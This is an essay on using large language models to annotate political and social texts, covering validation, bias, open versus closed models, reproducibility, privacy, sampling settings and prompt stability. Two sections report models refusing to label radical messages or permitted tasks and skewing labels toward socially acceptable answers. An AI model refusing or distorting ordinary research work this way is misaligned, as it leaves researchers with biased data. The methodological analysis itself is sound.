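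Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. One correction method brought the rate of false differences down to the conventional 5% with as few as 100 human labels. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, the rate stayed between 30% and 38%. But the corrections also missed far more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used model labels.

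This is a serious challenge to using a moderately accurate model only to estimate a percentage or compare two large groups. A model is more useful when it is very accurate, when the researcher can afford only a few human labels, or when the study needs a label for every text.

### Whether human coders have the same faults

Törnberg defends the models by arguing that human coders share many of their faults and have an additional one. People remember the texts they have already coded, so their definitions tend to shift during a project. If they code speeches in chronological order, this shift can look like a historical trend. A model that reads each text separately avoids this problem, although human coders can largely avoid it too by working in random order.

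Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas one model repeats its mistakes across the whole collection. If three coders each err independently on 20% of texts, their majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. Asking the same model three times doesn't reduce errors if it gives the same answer each time. Rewording the prompt is also a poor substitute for a second coder. Researchers at Caltech found that better prompts corrected only 34.8% of a model's initial errors, and rarely the ones it had made with high confidence.

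But human errors overlap too. The three experts in Törnberg's party-guessing experiment were right 83% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 86% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 92% of the time. Researchers can also combine different models. Yang and Wang found that leading models with similar scores gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions on a standard test, so some of their mistakes should cancel out. Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

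Some model errors may come from the training that makes chatbots polite and safe. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, June 2026) audited three small open-weight models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to test whether they favour socially acceptable labels over accurate ones. The models labelled tweets for six tasks, with four prompts per task. With the standard prompt, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of harmless ones. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen erred in the other direction, flagging 60.4% and 53.3% of harmless tweets.

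All three models also understated opposition to abortion. Human coders labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, but Zephyr's figure was 27.9% and the other two models' was 43.9%. No prompt fixed these problems in all three models. The best result for abortion was 53.9%, from Mistral with step-by-step reasoning.

Kotte found that Zephyr labeled 43.0% of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, even though it missed 31.6% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of harmless ones. The totals matched because the two kinds of error happened to cancel out. A researcher who checked only the total would have trusted the model, but calculating precision and recall, as Törnberg recommends, would have revealed the errors.

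The case that social desirability caused the errors is weaker. Kotte attributes missed hate speech to reluctance to use a harsh label and false alarms to overcorrection, so errors in either direction fit the theory. The models also differ in several ways besides their safety training, as Kotte acknowledges. The prompts named the labels without defining them, which may have caused some of the errors. Kotte does not generalise the error rates to larger models.

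Whatever their error rates, models make it easier than human coders do to redo an annotation after a disappointing result. Changing a prompt takes almost no time or money, while hiring and training a new team of coders is slow and expensive. Human coding has biases too, but a researcher has far fewer chances to choose among them after seeing the results.

### When the human labels are wrong

Törnberg's final test measures the model against human labels, although he does not treat those labels as the truth while researchers are still developing the codebook. This makes sense because by the final test the researcher has settled on a definition and needs a fixed standard.

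Human labels can still contain mistakes, and a model that avoids those mistakes is marked wrong. If 10% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. The statistical correction has the same limit, because it estimates what the human coders would have found if they had read everything, so it keeps any bias they share. Records such as party membership avoid the problem, but most concepts have no such record. For those, the best available standard is usually a set of labels from several coders who work independently and then settle their differences.

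Fang and colleagues list a faster option, in which a strong model, ideally not the one being tested, proposes labels and people check them. But this can encourage the deference to models that Törnberg warns about. The test is more independent if coders label the validation set without seeing any model's answers.

### Texts in the training data

Researchers normally test a classifier on texts that it did not see in training. With large language models this is often impossible, because the training data may include almost anything public. Törnberg argues that it does not matter if the model has seen the validation texts, as long as it has also seen the rest of the collection, because the validation set is then still representative. Background knowledge from training can even be necessary, since nobody can infer a politician's ideology from a message without knowing the issues of the time.

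When a model's training data covers only part of a collection, its labels may be worse for the rest. For example, a researcher who labels speeches from 2015 to 2026 with a model whose training data ends in 2024 could mistake worse labels in the last two years for a political change. Törnberg therefore recommends validating the labels for speeches from before and after the cutoff separately.

Törnberg warns against using public databases that already contain labels, because the model may reproduce the answers from memory. He thinks people often overstate this risk, but he expects researchers to show that it has not affected their results. His 2023 how-to guide does not follow this later advice, since it compared GPT-4 with the public Global Populism Database.

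A model's prior knowledge of well-known people can also affect its labels. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models texts about 995 public figures and repeated the test with the names of unknown people. The models followed the text when it contradicted their prior knowledge of a famous person, but sometimes relied on that knowledge when the text lacked the relevant information. Two models rated the leadership of a job applicant with few documented qualifications 0.22 and 0.28 points higher when the applicant was given a famous name.

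A model might similarly rate a routine speech about roads as more populist because it recognises the speaker as a famous populist. Validation would miss this if the human coders recognised the speaker too. Researchers can check for it by replacing the names in a sample of texts with unfamiliar ones and seeing whether the model's labels change.

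## Open or closed models, and whether results can be reproduced

Validation shows how one particular model performed, and other researchers can repeat the test only if they can still run that model. Törnberg's first recommendation is therefore about which model to use. When he wrote his guide, most annotation studies used OpenAI's closed models, and few explained why. Törnberg wants researchers to justify the choice by six criteria:

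- Reproducibility: the project uses one fixed version, which others will be able to run later.
- Ethics and legality: the model's use complies with privacy law, and the provider does not store the research data.
- Transparency: outsiders can examine the model's methods, data sources and limitations.
- Culture and language: the model works well in the language and culture of the texts. Many models favour English and the United States, which can bias a comparison between countries.
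- Scalability: the researcher can afford the time and money to label the whole collection.
- Complexity: the model is capable enough for the task.

Törnberg recommends that researchers use an open-source model with publicly known training data by default, and run it on their own machines. He also suggests checking whether several models give the same results, and he advises against chat websites, where users cannot fix the version or the settings. But he accepts that a small open model may fail at a complicated task, so a researcher may have to use a model like GPT-4.

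### Models that change or disappear

A company can change a closed model without telling its users. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test on prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% within three months in 2023. If a model changed like that halfway through a project, researchers could mistake the effect for a trend in the texts.

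Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version through the API, the interface that lets a program send texts to a model. But dated versions do not last. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-4-0314, which Törnberg used in his party-guessing experiment, on March 26, 2026. That was 18 months after his article appeared. Ordinary requests to that version no longer work, though OpenAI sometimes lets customers arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

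A replacement can also be hard to notice. Make, an automation company, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that their existing workflows might still display the old model's name but would run on GPT-4.1. Someone who tried to repeat Törnberg's experiment in such a workflow could get results from the wrong model.

The last versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gives October 14, 2026 as the notice date for this shutdown. That is only three months' notice, and peer review can easily take longer.

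### Whether researchers should avoid closed models

Some critics think these problems should rule out closed models. Törnberg cites Étienne Ollion and colleagues (2024) among the scholars who warn against using language models for annotation at all and consider them incompatible with open science. The political scientist Arthur Spirling argued against closed models in 2023. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he objected that companies do not let outsiders inspect their models, do not disclose the training documents, and may change the data or their business at any time. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for psychology in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*.

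This is a stronger objection than doubts about accuracy, because even a perfect validation score would not answer it.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated the same labelling tasks over several months to test how serious the problem is. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report that the labels varied enough to affect downstream estimates and their statistical significance. Most of the models varied more than crowd workers did, but an open-weight Llama model (one whose parameters anyone can download) varied less when it ran on the researchers' own machine. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera conclude that the problem may lie with closed models rather than with language models in general. They also object that the test compared several models with only one pool of crowd workers, and that several pools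 might have varied more.

Another reply is that researchers have always relied on tools they cannot inspect. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares commercial language models with the proprietary software that economists already use. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an installed copy of a statistics program usually keeps working after the company releases a new version, while a hosted model stops working when the company switches it off.

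A better defence of using a closed model depends on what the researcher wants to show. Michaelov and colleagues are concerned with claims about models, and even they accept a closed model as proof that something is possible. Törnberg's experiment still shows that a model could outperform three experts at guessing political parties, although nobody can now use the standard API to test that version on other tasks. In most annotation projects, the claim is about the texts. If the researcher publishes the texts, the model's labels and the human labels, others can read a sample and check the result without the model. They cannot try a different prompt on the same model or use it to label new texts, and if copyright prevents the researcher from sharing the original texts, they can check very little.

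### How well open-weight models annotate

The main argument for closed models is that they perform better on hard tasks and need no special hardware. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested this in May 2026 on 34 political science tasks, most with 500 texts. He ran five open-weight models on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory and compared them with four models he used through company APIs.

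Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1 score, 0.668, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.660. The best laptop model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.648. When Hilbig compared the best API model with the best laptop model on each task, the API models led by only 0.015 on average, and a laptop model matched or beat them on nine tasks.

The gap between API and laptop models depended on the task. On simple tasks, with short instructions and about two labels in regular use, the best API models averaged 0.740 and the best laptop models 0.735. On tasks with at least eight labels in regular use, or several answers per text, the best API models averaged 0.605 and the best laptop models 0.555. Part of the gap may exist because Hilbig had OpenAI's models reason before answering but switched reasoning off for the laptop models.

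Given these results, there is little reason to choose a closed model for a yes-or-no question before trying an open-weight one. For a codebook with many categories, a closed model may still be worth the loss of control. Hilbig's test also understates what open-weight models can do, since a university server can run larger ones than a laptop can. Both open-weight and closed models have probably improved since May, and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements for older ones.

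A laptop can handle a fairly large project. Gemma 4 31B took about 29 minutes to label 500 texts, so 100,000 similar texts would take about four days. A slightly smaller version, Gemma 4 26B, would take about one day. At the prices Hilbig reports, the same job would cost roughly $430 with GPT-5.5 or $24 with GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 0.632. If a collection is too large for any of these, Törnberg suggests having a language model label part of it and using those labels to train a smaller, faster classifier.

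### Downloadable weights and public training data

Researchers can be sure of reusing the same version of an open-weight model only if they keep the copy they downloaded, because the owner can update or remove the model. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the source and date of the download, the software and the hardware, and storing a copy to share if the licence allows it.

Törnberg's default also requires publicly known training data, which is much rarer. The companies behind Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral let people download the weights but have not published the full training data. The OLMo 3 models meet his standard. *Large Language Model as a Service*, the catalogue of the hosting company Cloud Temple, lists versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters and describes them as open in data, code and weights. The larger one should run on ordinary university hardware, since Hilbig's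 laptop could run a compressed model with 31 billion parameters.

It is less clear how well OLMo 3 annotates. Hilbig did not test it, and it is not among the seven open-weight models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. A researcher who follows Törnberg's default strictly therefore has less evidence of how well the model annotates than one who accepts a model with only open weights.

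For most projects, open weights are probably enough, because they let others run the same model. Public training data matters more when the researcher validates on a published dataset. Hilbig, for example, could not rule out that the models had seen some of his test data during training. When the training data is public, a researcher can search it for the test data.

### Privacy, consent and copyright

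Sending texts to a company can break the law or a promise to the people who wrote them. Törnberg advises researchers to send as little data as possible, to remove personal information first, and to find out where the company stores and processes the rest. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area and may require a written data processing agreement with the provider. Copyright can also be an obstacle, such as when a university's licence for a newspaper database doesn't allow researchers to pass the articles on to an AI company.

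Removing names does not always make a text anonymous, because anyone can search for the exact wording of a public post. Törnberg adds that people who posted publicly probably did not consider how much a language model could infer from their messages, so he does not think public access settles the ethical question.

Törnberg's advice on consent is stricter than the law. He tells researchers to obtain explicit consent from everyone whose personal data they analyse with a language model, and Fang and colleagues likewise write that annotating personal data through a cloud API requires it. But under the GDPR, consent is only one of several possible legal grounds for processing personal data. A university would normally rely on another, such as research in the public interest, and nobody could get consent from every speaker in forty years of parliamentary debates. Consent is more important for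 interviews and surveys, where participants agreed to particular uses of their answers.

Running a model locally avoids sending the texts to a company, though the researcher still has to protect the data and respect people's expectations. An open-weight model doesn't avoid this transfer if it runs on an outside service. Fang and colleagues, in their examples, run open-weight models through Hugging Face and Groq, so the texts leave the researcher's computer.

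### Texts that a model refuses to label

Companies train many models to avoid controversial subjects. Törnberg warns that such a model may refuse to label radical political messages, or may label them badly. It may also refuse certain tasks, such as guessing an author's gender.

Dropping texts that the model refuses to label can distort the result, just as dropping texts labelled "Unclear" can. If the model refuses the most extreme speeches in a collection, leaving them out makes the collection look more moderate than it is. It is worth counting refusals separately for each group or period and having people label the refused texts.

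Open-weight models can refuse too, because the training that causes refusals changes the weights themselves. Closed models may also have separate filters, which companies rarely document, according to Michaelov and colleagues. A researcher who runs a model locally at least knows that no hidden filter has changed the answer.

### Temperature and top-p

Even with a fixed model and prompt, the same text can get different labels. A language model does not produce a label directly. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and the program then picks one. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable token:

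new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Here p is the original probability and T is the temperature. The table shows how often the program would pick the more probable of two labels, for a fairly clear text and a borderline one.

| Temperature | Original split 60/40 | Original split 52/48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 69% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

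Törnberg recommends a temperature of 0 for annotation. Even at 0.1, the borderline text would get the other label in almost a third of runs.

Top-p limits the choice to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value. Törnberg recommends 0.2 to 0.4, with a temperature above 0. For a choice between two labels, this has much the same effect as a temperature of 0, because the more probable label always has at least half the probability and is the only one kept. With twelve topics, the result can still vary. If the top two have probabilities of 25% and 20%, a top-p of 0.4 keeps both.

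Törnberg asks researchers to report every setting, including the defaults. Fang and colleagues also suggest fixing the seed, the number that starts the random selection, but not every model or API allows this.

Some randomness remains in practice even at a temperature of 0, which should remove it. The chips that run these models do many calculations in parallel with rounded numbers, and small differences in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely labels the model picks. If the model reasons before it answers, one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Michaelov and colleagues report that the major closed APIs do not offer fully repeatable output at any setting.

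Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore think a replication should succeed if it produces a similar range of results, even if the output isn't identical. They propose running the task several times and reporting the range of results, along with the range of any estimate calculated from the labels. This is more realistic than requiring identical labels and shows readers how much a result can vary between runs, but it still requires access to the model.

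### Measuring prompt stability

Törnberg recommends testing whether labels change when the researcher repeats or rewords a prompt. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, describe a program that automates this test. They first released it in 2024 and revised the paper in May 2026. The Prompt Stability Score works as follows:

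1. The researcher writes a prompt with a fixed answer format and selects a sample of texts, up to 500 in the paper.
2. The model labels the sample 30 times with the same prompt. The program calculates Krippendorff's alpha as if each run were a different coder.
3. A separate model called PEGASUS writes ten new versions of the prompt at each of 25 temperatures. Low temperatures give close paraphrases, while high ones can give versions that no longer make sense.
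4. The first model labels the same texts with each version, and the program calculates alpha across the versions at each temperature.

Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough benchmark for both kinds of stability. For reworded prompts, they look mainly at paraphraser temperatures up to about 2, where the prompts should keep their meaning. A low score at a high temperature may only show that the paraphraser, PEGASUS, has garbled the instructions.

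They tried the method on six datasets, with two tasks for each: American senators' tweets, British party manifestos, *New York Times* articles, tweets about political figures and issues, answers to a British election survey, and profiles of American voters. GPT-3.5 labeled most tasks consistently when the prompt stayed the same, but less consistently when they reworded it. With reworded prompts, alpha soon fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely when the model judged the tone of news articles, opinions about Trump, or the issue a survey respondent considered most important.

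On the survey answers, GPT-3.5 often did not follow the required format, and stability rose sharply once the team removed the badly formatted replies. Removing such replies hardly helped when the model had to predict a person's vote from a profile without party or ideology, probably because the profile contained too little information.

The full set of tests produced about 3.1 million labels and cost about $158. A 2% sample, which would cost about $3, showed the same basic pattern for most datasets. The full set would cost about $797 with GPT-4o, so a small sample makes more sense with an expensive model.

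Most of the results come from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown five months after the revision, so they are weak evidence about current models. In a smaller comparison on the manifestos, GPT-4o was more stable than an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The difference may be due more to the DeepSeek model's small size than to its open weights.

In his 2024 guide, Törnberg calls stability a "useful shortcut" for checking whether a model can code reliably, "without the need for a validation procedure". Barrie and colleagues, including Törnberg, later wrote that a "highly stable classifier can still be wrong". They are right, because a model can make the same mistake in every run. Törnberg may have meant only that researchers can measure consistency without human labels, since the same guide requires validation for publication. But someone who read only that passage could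 easily take it as permission to skip validation.

Barrie and colleagues make better use of the test by recommending that researchers measure stability first, because it is cheap, and pay for human labels only once the model gives consistent answers. A low score is a reason to look for a vague definition, badly formatted replies or a weak model before going further. A high score means only that the prompt is ready for validation. In the party-guessing experiment, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.982 when Törnberg made small changes to the instructions, but he could tell that its answers were right only because he knew each politician's party.
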